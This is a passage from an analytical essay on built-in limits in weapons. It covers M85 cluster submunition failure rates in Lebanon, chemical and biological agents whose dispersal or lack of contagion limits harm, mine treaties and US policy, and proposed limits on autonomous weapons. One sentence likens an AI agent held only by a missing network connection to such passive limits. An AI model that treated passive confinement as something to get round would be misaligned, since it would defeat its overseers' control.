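Together these make 42 duds among 392 submunitions, or 10.7%. A 1% rate would have produced about four. The calculation leaves out shells that failed to open properly, in order to measure the submunition alone. At Bafliyah, three such shells left another 43 duds, so people farming the valley face 49 in total. Including those 43 would raise the site's rate to 25%.

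Eight shells are a small sample, and the sites were not chosen at random. Clearance teams reported places where they had found duds, so the study excluded shells that left none. At a true failure rate of 1%, about 61% of shells would leave no duds. The average failure rate across Lebanon could therefore have been below 10%. But this bias cannot reconcile the findings with the manufacturer's claim. If submunitions fail independently at 1%, a shell leaves six or more duds about once in 100,000 firings, and 17 duds from three shells would be far rarer.

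Other estimates were mostly lower. Chris Clark, who managed the UN's mine action centre in south Lebanon, put the rate at 5–10%, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon*. The Mines Advisory Group, a clearance charity, estimated 1.5–3% at one site after a quick visit, but expected a full search to find more. In Iraq, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4–8%. The best estimate is probably 5–12%, in conditions that favoured the weapon. The ground was mostly hard, the ammunition was in good condition and the gunners were professionals under little fire.

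About half of the Lebanese duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, compared with one in eleven or twelve in Norway. Applying that half to a total of 10% gives a rough comparison:

| | Norway, 2006 | South Lebanon |
|---|---|---|
| Never armed properly | 1.01% | About 5% |
| Armed, but both fuzes failed | 0.10% | About 5% |
| All duds | 1.11% | About 10% |

Both parts grew, the second about fiftyfold. So submunitions that had never armed only partly explain the back-up's poor performance in combat.

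The self-destruct fuze probably still prevented some duds. Israel also fired a nearly identical submunition without the fuze, and the UN centre commonly found 15% of those unexploded. If the two types are otherwise comparable, the fuze prevented between a third and two-thirds of the duds. King and colleagues were more cautious, because age and manufacturing could explain some of the M85's advantage over older American types. The fuze also makes clearance harder, because teams cannot neutralise an armed M85 by hand as they often do with simpler submunitions.

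### Duds that never armed

IMI preferred the "hazardous dud rate", which counts only armed duds, and put it at 0.06% for the M85. The evidence from Lebanon suggests a rate of about 5%, roughly 83 times as high.

The measure also assumes that an unarmed dud is safe, much as the US delegation in Geneva claimed that mines which had never activated were harmless. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment expected to confirm this for submunitions. It put unarmed duds from the test firings into cement mixers for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling or transport, and 18 of the 93 M85s exploded. A cement mixer is harsher than a child picking up a dud, so the 19% rate is a poor estimate of the risk from a single touch, but the result does rule out treating unarmed duds as harmless.

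### Replies from the manufacturer and governments

IMI did not accept the result. Ynetnews reported in 2008, after the study came out, that the company still claimed a dud rate below 1%. Israeli defence officials responded to a different criticism, the UN's estimate that 30–40% of all the submunitions fired into Lebanon had failed. They put the overall rate below 15%, although Israel had earlier said it was under 10%. They blamed old American stock and said Israel was now buying the M85 instead. The officials were probably right that the American types failed more often, as the study also found, but both Israeli figures cover all submunitions, so they don't rebut the count of M85s.

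Switzerland argued that it had modified its version of the M85. King and colleagues replied that minor design changes could not prevent most of the failures they had found, which came from damage in flight, ageing, human error and terrain.

During a 2007 Australian Senate inquiry into a bill to ban cluster munitions, IMI had argued that the ban should exempt new submunitions with extremely low failure rates. In a letter to the inquiry, it compared the M85's 0.06% hazardous dud rate with UN figures of 20–40% for American types, although the UN figures evidently covered all duds. Campaigners doubted that self-destruct fuzes were reliable enough. In the Parliament of Australia's *Main findings*, the committee accepted that the bill's definition was too broad and did not properly account for such technical advances.

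In March 2007, Britain banned "dumb" cluster munitions but kept the M85, which it called "smart", according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *UK moves closer to cluster bomb ban* (2007). It still kept the M85 at the start of May 2008, five months after the study, but on 28 May the prime minister announced the withdrawal of every British cluster munition. In a letter in *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence* (Cooke, 2008), the Foreign Office confirmed that this included the M85, which the new Convention on Cluster Munitions prohibits. It did not concede that the M85 was unreliable, and it still classed the British version as something other than "dumb" because of its self-destruct fuze.

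### One per cent of four million

Suppose the M85 and every other submunition had met the 1% standard. The number of duds would still depend on how many Israel fired, which it never published. The UN centre started from a press report of 160,000 artillery shells and assumed that 10–20% of them were cluster shells with 88 submunitions each. It then added 1,800 rockets with 644 submunitions each, a number that came from Israeli soldiers. The total is between 2.6 and 4 million. At the upper end:

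4,000,000 × 0.01 = 40,000 duds

Israeli soldiers told Human Rights Watch about another 1,000 rockets, which would raise the upper estimates to 4.6 million submunitions and 46,000 duds. Most of the submunitions fell in an area about the size of Rhode Island. Four million submunitions would leave 400 duds even at the one-in-10,000 failure rate that the Pentagon claims for the timers in its mines.

The real number of duds was much higher than 40,000. By January 2008, clearance teams had destroyed about 138,000 Israeli duds of all types, or about 3.5% of 4 million, and many more were still in the ground. The UN centre assumed an average failure rate of 25%, which would mean up to a million duds, but too few had been cleared by then to tell whether that or Israel's own estimate was closer.

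Norwegian People's Aid, which reissued the M85 study in September 2025, makes the same point with an American missile that can carry either a single warhead or 950 submunitions. If 10% of warheads and submunitions failed, 500 missiles of the first type would leave 50 duds and 500 of the second would leave 47,500. A limiter that is reliable enough for one large weapon may be far too unreliable for a weapon that an army scatters by the million.

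### The American 1% requirement

In January 2001, before the Lebanon war, US Defense Secretary William Cohen set the 1% figure as a goal for submunitions entering full production from 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014), a Pentagon policy of June 2008 required any cluster munition that American forces used after 2018 to leave less than 1% of its submunitions unexploded, with no waivers. Until then, the heads of regional commands could approve less reliable ones.

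The policy had some effect. In December 2008 the Army stopped buying a rocket warhead whose submunitions had a dud rate of up to 5%. The Air Force already had a weapon that met the standard, which carried a small number of submunitions that seek individual vehicles. But the Pentagon estimated that more than 80% of American cluster munitions were in the Army's artillery stockpile, and the Army would have had to replace or refit them.

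Congress also wrote a 1% limit into its rules for exports. The limit is lenient in covering only submunitions that fail "after arming", which, read literally, leaves out those that never arm, as IMI's hazardous dud rate does. But it is strict in applying "across the range of intended operational environments", which includes mud and sand as well as a gravel test range. The M85 would have passed easily in the Norwegian tests, where 0.1% failed, but not in Lebanon, where about 5% did.

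In November 2017, before the deadline for American forces to meet the requirement, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the 2008 policy with one that let the military keep its existing cluster munitions until it had enough better ones, and let commanders keep approving their use. In July 2023 President Biden waived the export limit to send artillery cluster shells to Ukraine. The Pentagon said their dud rate was no higher than 2.35%. In *M85 study revisited* (2025), Østern, who co-wrote the M85 study, identifies the submunitions sent as M42s and M46s. An Army study from 2000, cited by GAO, had put the dud rate of artillery-fired M42s and M46s above 14%. The Pentagon said it would choose shells with low dud rates in recent tests, which may explain part of the difference, but those rates were measured in tests rather than in combat.

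### Claims for newer submunitions

Lithuania revived the argument for technical improvement when it gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It wrote that advances in technology had reduced the risk of duds and that it would adopt munitions with better safety mechanisms and self-destruct features. The passage Østern quotes includes no failure rate or product name.

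Norwegian People's Aid disputes this. It accepts that manufacturers, notably in Russia, have developed new self-destruct mechanisms since 2008, but says that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. It also rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Its notice presents no new field survey, so its judgment rests on the M85 and three decades of clearance work. The physical reasons behind that judgment still apply to small submunitions packed tightly into a shell, but less clearly to weapons with only a few larger ones, which the 2007 study did not assess.

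There is little field evidence on the newest types. Truthout's *Evidence Shows Israel Used Weapon Banned for Its Civilian Impact on Lebanon* reports that The Guardian found remnants of newer Israeli cluster munitions in three valleys south of the Litani river, the first evidence of their use in Lebanon since 2006. Truthout also says that up to 40% of submunitions fail to explode, but this figure covers cluster munitions in general. The remnants show that the newer types were used, but calculating their failure rate would require a count of both shells and duds.

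## Chemical agents that disperse and biological agents that are not contagious

Mines and submunitions usually contain parts that limit them, but chemical and biological weapons usually don't. Some chemical agents stop being dangerous because moving air dilutes them. Some biological agents sicken the people who inhale them but don't spread from person to person, so the number of cases cannot grow by itself. Both limits are passive, like the battery in a mine, but dispersal depends on the weather, which no one can choose the way a manufacturer chooses a battery.

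The two limits also address different hazards. Dispersal shortens persistence, and a lack of contagion removes one kind of self-replication. Neither confines spread.

### Ground that an attacker could enter

Armies classify chemical agents by how long they leave a place dangerous. A persistent agent contaminates soil, buildings and equipment for days or longer. A non-persistent agent usually clears from open ground within minutes or hours, but it can be just as deadly while it lasts.

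An attacker that wants to occupy a position has reason to prefer a short-lived agent, because its own soldiers will soon be there. In April 1918, German artillery heavily shelled the French town of Armentières with a persistent agent. The infantry then attacked north and south of the town because entering it was unsafe.

Both uses appear in Cold War planning. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a declassified report to the National Security Council, describes a Soviet doctrine in which chemical attacks would help ground forces advance. It also describes how mines filled with persistent agents could reinforce an ordinary minefield meant to keep people out. Even an army that expected the air to clear had to bring masks and protective clothing, which the report lists as a burden on its movement.

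The minutes of a White House meeting that October, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record the attacker's motive more bluntly. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, asked whether the United States would use a chemical that disabled people without killing them if it were fighting over an island. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it would, there or anywhere "we want to acquire real estate without destroying it". This kind of limit mainly benefits the attacker, whether or not it also benefits the people who live there.

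### The wind at Loos

The British Army first used poison gas on 25 September 1915, near the village of Loos in northern France. The plan relied on the wind to carry chlorine over the German trenches and then clear it away before the infantry arrived. The air was almost still that morning. Shortly after five o'clock, General Douglas Haig, who commanded the attack, judged the wind by watching the smoke from an aide's cigarette. The smoke drifted towards the German lines, and Haig let the attack go ahead.

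In the south, the gas reached the German trenches, and British troops captured Loos the same day. Further north, it hung between the two armies or drifted back over the British troops who had released it. The gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers, seven of whom died. They were a small part of the 59,247 British casualties in the battle, which lasted until 8 October without a British breakthrough.

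The limit on persistence worked at Loos, because the chlorine did thin out. The problem was where the gas spread, and its short life did not protect the soldiers who breathed it before it dispersed. Haig could choose when to attack, but he could not control where the wind carried the gas after its release.

German troops had the same experience seven months later at Hulluch, about a mile to the north. Over three days in April 1916 their gas caused about 1,260 British casualties. On the last day the wind turned and blew a cloud back over the German trenches. An incomplete count puts German gas casualties at about 1,500, which would mean the gas hurt more attackers than defenders.

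Later weapons could release their contents much further from the user, which reduced this danger to the attacker, but their effects still depended on the weather. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported "considerable uncertainty" about how some agents would behave in different terrain and weather. Unlike a test of mine timers, a test of a gas cloud applies only to the weather on that day.

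An AI agent could also have this sort of limit, though the analogy is loose. If an agent stays on one machine only because that machine has no network connection, anyone who plugs in a network cable removes the limit without changing the agent.

### Hospital staff in Tokyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent that armies class as non-persistent, on commuter trains in Tokyo. The attack killed 13 people, and 6,226 reported injuries to the police, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*.

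Sarin also harmed people in hospitals who had been nowhere near the trains, because it evaporated from patients' clothes into the indoor air. *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of the medical literature, summarises a report by Nozaki and colleagues on 15 clinicians exposed this way. Six needed atropine, a drug that counters nerve agents. The staff had treated patients for six hours before anyone confirmed what the poison was.

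St Luke's International Hospital received about 640 patients that day. In a later survey, 110 of the 472 staff who replied, or 23%, reported symptoms, most of them mild. Staff who had worked in the hospital chapel, a poorly ventilated room used as an overflow ward, were the most likely to report symptoms.

"Non-persistent" therefore describes how an agent behaves in the open air. Patients unknowingly carried the sarin out of those conditions, and neither the cult nor the hospitals controlled where it went next. Accidental releases can also spread through patients. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents* cites a study of accidental chemical releases in the United States, which found that contaminated patients had injured 17 medical workers over three years.

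The injuries also outlasted the chemical. The ten-year study of Tokyo survivors, which began five years after the attack, found long-term effects. A measure of persistence that covers only the time until the air is safe, just as mine-years cover only the time until a mine goes dead, omits these effects.

### Why the American agents did not pass between people

The United States ran an offensive biological weapons programme from 1942 until President Richard Nixon ended it in November 1969. By then the Army had stockpiled seven agents. None of them was contagious from person to person, according to *Biological warfare*, a 2000 book review in *Issues in Science and Technology* by Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in the history of these weapons. Two of the seven were toxins, poisons that living things produce but that cannot themselves reproduce.

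The Army most likely chose non-contagious agents for the sake of control. An army that planned to occupy an island would not want its soldiers to catch the disease from the inhabitants or carry it home. The declassified papers from 1969 are consistent with this explanation, but they don't include the Army's reasons for choosing its agents.

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group warned that it was difficult to confine the effects of biological weapons to a target area, and that some diseases could spread beyond the people first infected. Its first argument against keeping lethal biological weapons was the uncertain control over the area they affected. A footnote gave the opposing view that tests had shown control to be possible in anything short of a strategic attack, although the weapons needed large safety zones.

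At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that "the population could be prepared". According to the minutes, nobody gave the more reassuring answer that the Army's agents did not pass between people. Later Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, said that an effective chemical incapacitant would be more useful than a biological one because it would act quickly and predictably and would not be contagious. His remark shows that officials counted contagion as a military drawback, but it cannot explain the choice of particular agents either, because he was comparing two classes of weapon.

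Kissinger also asked at the meeting whether "incapacitating" weapons might kill people who were already weak. Vannoy acknowledged that there would be some deaths, possibly among children, the elderly and the sick.

Tucker's statement covers only the Army's stockpile, not everything the government held. According to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), a guide to the declassified papers, the Central Intelligence Agency kept a small collection of biological agents in violation of Nixon's ban. The collection included smallpox, which is highly contagious.

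Nixon justified the decision partly by saying that biological weapons could cause "global epidemics". Tucker calls this a red herring, since the American agents could not have caused one. He also rejects Nixon's claim that the weapons were unpredictable, because extensive field trials had shown them to be fairly predictable. Tucker is right about the stockpile, but Nixon was renouncing a whole class of weapons, including any that later American programmes might have added and any that other countries might build, and his warning was accurate for some of those.

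The evidence on predictability is more mixed than Tucker allows. McRae told the October meeting that there was little data for judging how well biological weapons would work, even on an island. A lack of contagion also did not tightly limit how far an agent could travel. In the largest of a series of American trials over the Pacific in 1964, a cloud travelled more than 60 miles before it lost its infectiousness.

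### Soviet work on contagious disease

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest programme to make them. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a GAO report, says that the programme worked on plague and smallpox. Plague can pass between people when it infects the lungs.

It is less clear why Soviet planners wanted contagious agents, because the records remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) is the best account and draws on interviews with scientists who had worked in the programme. None of them had clearance to see war plans, so their views on intended use are educated guesses. They suggest that a contagious disease might be useful against survivors of a nuclear war in the United States, which is an ocean away, but would be too dangerous to use against China because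 it could spread through neighbouring countries.

On this reasoning, the ocean limited the spread of disease, but it did so poorly. Smallpox crossed the Atlantic on European ships in the sixteenth century, long before air travel.

Simple arithmetic shows what contagion adds. Suppose that a weapon infects 100 people and that each case infects *R* others on average:

total cases = 100 × (1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …)

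If *R* is zero, the total stays at 100. If it is one half, the outbreak dies out at about 200. If it is two, cases reach 6,300 after five further rounds and keep rising until people become immune or somebody interrupts transmission. The number of people exposed therefore limits the total when *R* is zero, whereas the total for a contagious agent depends mostly on what happens after the attack.

Two Soviet accidents show how much work it takes to stop a chain of infection. According to Zilinskas, the deputy director of a military institute caught plague during vaccine research in 1937 and travelled to Moscow without knowing he was infected. He infected two other people, and all three died. Health officials acted quickly enough to prevent further cases, and the government moved the institute to an island.

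The second accident began at a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Zilinskas writes that smallpox virus escaped during an open-air test in 1972 and that the wind carried it to a research ship, where it infected a scientist. By the time the ship returned to the port of Aralsk, the disease had spread to 11 others, five of whom died. An earlier study that Zilinskas edited with Tucker dates the outbreak to 1971 and gives ten cases and three deaths, so the details are uncertain. By either count, the outbreak was small because health workers isolated contacts and vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in less than two weeks.

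That response was an active limiter supplied from outside the weapon, and it depended on a vaccine, enough staff and an early diagnosis. A non-contagious agent needs no such effort to keep the disease from passing between people. It can still do harm for decades, as British experience with anthrax shows, or at a great distance, as Soviet experience shows.

### Gruinard Island

In 1942 British scientists tested anthrax bombs on sheep on Gruinard, an uninhabited Scottish island of 196 hectares about a kilometre offshore. Anthrax almost never passes from one person to another. But the bacterium multiplies inside each victim, and its dormant form, the spore, can survive for decades, as *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* explains.

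The government closed the island to the public, had it decontaminated in 1986 and declared it safe in 1990, after 48 years. By comparison, the treaty standard for scattered anti-personnel mines requires that nearly all of them no longer work after 120 days.

The anthrax also spread beyond the island. In *The Living Weapon*, a television documentary, the author Brian Balmer describes how the team put the dead sheep at the foot of a cliff and set off explosives to bury them. The blast threw one or two into the sea, and they floated away. Animals on the mainland soon began dying. The security services invented a story about Greek sailors throwing infected carcasses overboard, and the government compensated farmers "on behalf of the Greek government".

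A disease that does not spread between people can therefore still pass from one victim to another through a carcass.

The sea around Gruinard was a reasonable barrier against accidental spread, but people with a boat could still carry the hazard away deliberately. In 1981 a group calling itself the Dark Harvest Commando demanded that the government clean up the island and said it had removed 300 pounds of contaminated soil. It left a package outside Porton Down, the military research centre in southern England, and tests found anthrax in it. A second package, left in Blackpool, held similar soil but no anthrax.

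### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In 1979, Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, had a military plant that produced anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines then ran for several hours, and the wind carried anthrax over part of the city and, according to Zilinskas, six villages beyond it.

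Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. They reported 96 cases and 66 deaths between 4 April and 18 May. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and one article put them as high as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept their own notes and tissue samples. In 1993 they and two colleagues published findings from 42 autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax rather than eaten it in bad meat.

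A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed survivors and victims' families and published its results in *Science* in 1994. The team identified 77 victims, 66 of whom had died, and mapped where they had been on Monday 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the plant, and livestock had died in villages up to 50 kilometres further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day.

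The map is stronger evidence than any of the death counts, because cases caused by infected meat would not have lined up with the wind. The Soviet total of 96 cases included 17 skin infections, and the remaining 79 are only two more than Meselson's team found. The higher death counts rest on testimony that nobody can now check against hospital files, so "at least 66" deaths is the safest statement.

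There is no sign that any victim caught the disease from another, and in that sense the limit held. Meselson's team reported that the authorities still ran a large vaccination programme, which began in mid-April and gave at least one dose to about 80% of some 59,000 eligible people in the affected district. Because the disease was not spreading from person to person, the vaccine could help only people who had inhaled spores but not yet fallen ill, or who might still come into contact with them. The leak killed many times more people than the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk. Anthrax can begin weeks after someone inhales the spores, and the last reported case came 46 days after the release.

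The people of Sverdlovsk had depended on a filter to keep the anthrax inside the plant. Once the filter was gone, using a non-contagious agent could prevent infected people from passing on the disease, but it did not protect those downwind from the initial release.

### Two bans with no exception for short-lived weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it left countries free to make and store them. Two later treaties banned making and storing them as well. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997.

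Unlike the mine protocol, neither treaty sets a permitted lifetime or failure rate. Both define what they ban mainly by purpose. The biological convention covers any agent or toxin held in types or quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This includes agents that never pass between people, as well as contagious ones such as smallpox, and toxins, which cannot replicate. The United States had renounced toxins separately in February 1970, after an internal debate about whether Nixon's first decision covered them.

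The chemical convention likewise does not distinguish between persistent and non-persistent agents. However, its definition of a riot control agent, such as tear gas, requires effects that "disappear within a short time following termination of exposure". Police may use these chemicals for law enforcement, but the convention forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare.

American officials had considered the reasons for such a rule in 1969, when their forces were using tear gas in Vietnam. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's case for using tear gas was that it could save the lives of civilians and soldiers. But the Group warned that using it in combat could blur the American promise not to use chemical weapons first, and that an enemy under attack might see no clear difference between an incapacitating agent and a lethal one. A limit that the victim cannot recognise in time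 may not prevent retaliation, even if it works as designed.

The two treaties differ most in how compliance can be checked. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades before Russia renounced the programme in 1992. The chemical convention created an inspectorate, which confirmed in July 2023 that members had destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles.

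## Whether a built-in limit justifies using the weapon

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons make no exception for agents that disperse quickly or don't pass between people. The United States takes a different view of mines and holds that a short enough life makes them acceptable. Its argument has three steps:

1. A timer and a battery that runs down shorten the time a mine stays dangerous.
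2. A short danger is acceptable in return for what the mine does for the army that lays it.
3. Armies may therefore use mines with these limits, even if they should give up mines without them.

The conclusion also depends on how many mines armies lay. If armies lay far more mines because they consider them safe, total harm could rise even though each mine does less harm.

### The American case for short-lived mines

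The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made this case in a memo and interim policy dated 2 December 2025. Mines protect defenders from tanks and infantry, slow attackers and steer them towards places where defenders can concentrate fire. They let defenders do this with fewer soldiers and less ammunition, which helps most when the enemy has the larger army.

The department says persistent mines can remain a hazard to civilians indefinitely, while mines that self-destruct and have a back-up "do not pose a long-term hazard". It concludes that mines in which these features work reliably "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks".

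About 220 mines that only just meet the international standard would create as many mine-years of hazard over 30 years as one mine without limiters.

American policy is also stricter than international law in some respects. Amended Protocol II lets armies hand-lay anti-personnel mines that have no timer, if they fence, mark and guard the area. The department, however, requires every mine, whether laid by hand or dropped from an aircraft, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up.

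An advocate could add that an army without mines would probably fire more shells and rockets, which also leave duds. The department hints at this in its point about saving ammunition but gives no figures.

### Short-lived mines or no mines

The factor of 220 compares short-lived mines with persistent ones, but American forces had used almost no anti-personnel mines of either kind for decades. Landmine Monitor's 2022 country profile, *United States Mine Ban Policy*, reports that they last used them in 1991, apart from a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. Using short-lived mines is more hazardous than using none. The factor of 220 is therefore a strong reason to prefer them to persistent mines, but a much weaker reason to start using them.

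Whether an army can do without anti-personnel mines is disputed. The Pentagon has long argued that it needs them in case North Korea invades South Korea. Many retired officers, including some who commanded forces in South Korea, have replied that the mines would have little or no military value there. Landmine Monitor reports that the United States has spent more than $2 billion over two decades on weapons that could replace them. One of these, a networked munition called Spider that a soldier sets off by command, has already been used in combat.

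### Ageing mines and a definition that ignores failure

The interim policy defines a persistent mine as one without a self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivation feature. A mine that has both therefore counts as non-persistent even if both features fail in the field. The Department of War limits its humanitarian claim to mines that work reliably, but it sets no maximum failure rate. It does require reliability checks on stored mines, particularly on these two features.

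Most of the American mines left in Kuwait had probably never armed, so they do not show that the timers failed. But the stockpile has since aged. The United States last made anti-personnel mines in 1997, and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that the failure rates of mines this old are unpredictable and often unknown. Age is probably a bigger problem for the timer than for the back-up, because an old battery should go flat sooner and disable the mine.

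### Harm before the timer runs out

The Stimson Center's other objection is that an anti-personnel mine endangers soldiers and children alike. Better timers do not answer this objection, because the mine is deadly to whoever finds it while it is active, whether that lasts days or weeks. Iranian media reported the deaths near Shiraz within about a day of the apparent drop, so even working timers might not have prevented them.

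Cluster munitions raise the same issue. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran's use of them, calling them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". If he is right, a lower dud rate cannot make them acceptable, because the submunitions that work explode over too wide an area.

Under American policy, a built-in limit can justify using a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) points out that the United States still buys and sells types of cluster munition that it says fail less than 1% of the time. Reports in February described a new Pentagon order, worth at least $210 million, with an Israeli state-owned manufacturer.

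### Whether limits lead to wider use

Built-in limits have led to wider permission to use weapons. In 2020 and again in 2025, the United States dropped its geographic restrictions on mines that it classed as non-persistent, and let the heads of its military commands approve their use.

Loosening the rules on a weapon does not always increase its use. The 2020 policy allowed the United States to acquire new anti-personnel mines, but it acquired none and laid none before President Biden reversed the policy in 2022. On this evidence, the fear that a built-in limit will make an army careless is plausible but unproven.

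The long-term hazard equals the number of mines laid multiplied by their failure rate, so better timers can offset wider use. The United States had about three million anti-personnel mines in 2022. If it laid all of them, about 3,000 would still work after 120 days at the failure rate the treaty allows, but only 18 at the Pentagon's 2020 figure of 6 in 1 million. Better timers cannot offset wider use in the first days or weeks, when every armed mine is dangerous and the harm grows with the number laid.

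### Who the limit protects

The Department of War says at the end of its interim policy that non-persistent systems lower the risk to American forces as well as to non-combatants. The Bush administration put the same two aims in the title of its 2004 policy, "Reducing Humanitarian Risk and Saving Lives of United States Soldiers". In 2002, the US delegation wanted timers partly so that American troops could move freely.

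The limit is just as useful to civilians when an army adopts it out of self-interest. That self-interest may even help them, because an army has more reason to maintain a device that protects its own soldiers. But villagers need somebody to tell them when a minefield should expire, while soldiers with accurate records already know. A farmer may also need to plough a field of dead mines that an army can go around.

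### How the treaties treat a built-in limit

| Treaty | Effect of a built-in limit |
|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Permits scattered anti-personnel mines that meet the standard, subject to rules on their use |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | None: the ban covers anti-personnel mines however long they last |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Exempts a weapon only if it also meets conditions on number, weight and targeting |

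The Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The ban therefore applies however long the mine lasts, whether four hours or forty years. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier sets off by command. According to Landmine Monitor, American officials relied on that distinction when they sent command-detonated Claymore mines to Ukraine.

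The Convention on Cluster Munitions does exempt some weapons with built-in limits, but the class is narrow. Each weapon must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each submunition must:

- weigh more than four kilograms;
- be designed to detect and engage a single target;
- have an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
- have an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A weapon must meet every condition to be exempt. The two electronic features limit how long unexploded submunitions stay dangerous. The other conditions limit how many submunitions land and what they hit, which also reduces the harm from submunitions that work. The M85, with 49 submunitions in a shell, is far from qualifying. The convention also sets no permitted failure rate, so a manufacturer cannot win an exemption with good test results.

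Amended Protocol II accepts much of the American argument and has the advantage of binding major military powers that have refused a ban. Compliance with the Mine Ban Treaty, which rejects the argument, is easier to check because nobody has to measure how often timers fail.

### American policy since 2014

The United States has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but twice in the past twelve years it has moved close to the treaty and then away.

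| Policy | Where American forces could use anti-personnel mines | Exception for built-in limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2014 | Korean Peninsula only | No |
| Trump, January 2020 | Anywhere, if non-persistent | Yes |
| Biden, June 2022 | Korean Peninsula only | No |
| Trump, December 2025 (interim) | Anywhere, if non-persistent | Yes |

Biden's policy also barred most transfers of anti-personnel mines. But in late 2024 he approved two shipments to Ukraine within twelve days, which the Stimson Center said violated the policy.

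The Obama policy had used the mines' batteries to limit the stockpile as well. The batteries have a shelf life of 36 years, and the administration decided not to extend their life or replace them. Landmine Monitor expected the whole stockpile to become unusable by the early 2030s. The 2025 policy allows the department to produce or buy new non-persistent mines, so the stockpile need not run out. A passive limiter like this works only while the owner chooses not to replace what runs out.

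In December 2025 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave officials until 2 March 2026 to recommend a permanent policy. He had already said he expected it to set no geographic limits, give the heads of military commands authority to use mines, and limit destruction to stocks that were inoperable or unsafe. The interim rules apply until he signs a replacement.

Under those rules, the head of a command may approve non-persistent mines in a major contingency or other exceptional circumstances, and must notify the secretary as soon as practicable afterwards. If the rules still applied in late March and the mines near Shiraz were American, the head of Central Command could have approved them without asking the secretary first.

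### Withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty

Some members have left the treaty or tried to. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were withdrawing in late 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty* (2025). Ukraine had announced its withdrawal on 29 June, but under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

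The five governments cited growing military threats from Russia. That is an argument about the need for mines, and it would also apply to persistent ones. Lithuania's argument for leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions relied instead on better self-destruct features. Leaving the mine ban does not commit the five states to short-lived mines, because Amended Protocol II would still allow them to lay persistent anti-personnel mines by hand in fenced and guarded areas.

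### Proposed limits on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing similar limits for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the parent treaty of Amended Protocol II. The convention's expert group in Geneva adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A landmine nearly fits this description, although it is debatable whether a mine identifies or selects anything.

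Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording could cover a loose and changing network of sensors, software and weapons whose parts may be impossible to list in advance. If so, deciding where to put a limiter would be harder than it is in a mine, which is a single object with one fuze and one battery.

The experts had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises. A draft from the Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went into more detail. Under this draft, states should:

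- limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

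A mine has some of these limits by nature, because it explodes only once and normally stays where it lands. A gun on a robotic vehicle can fire repeatedly and move. The mine rules have no equivalent to the ban on changing mission parameters, because a mine cannot alter its own timer setting.

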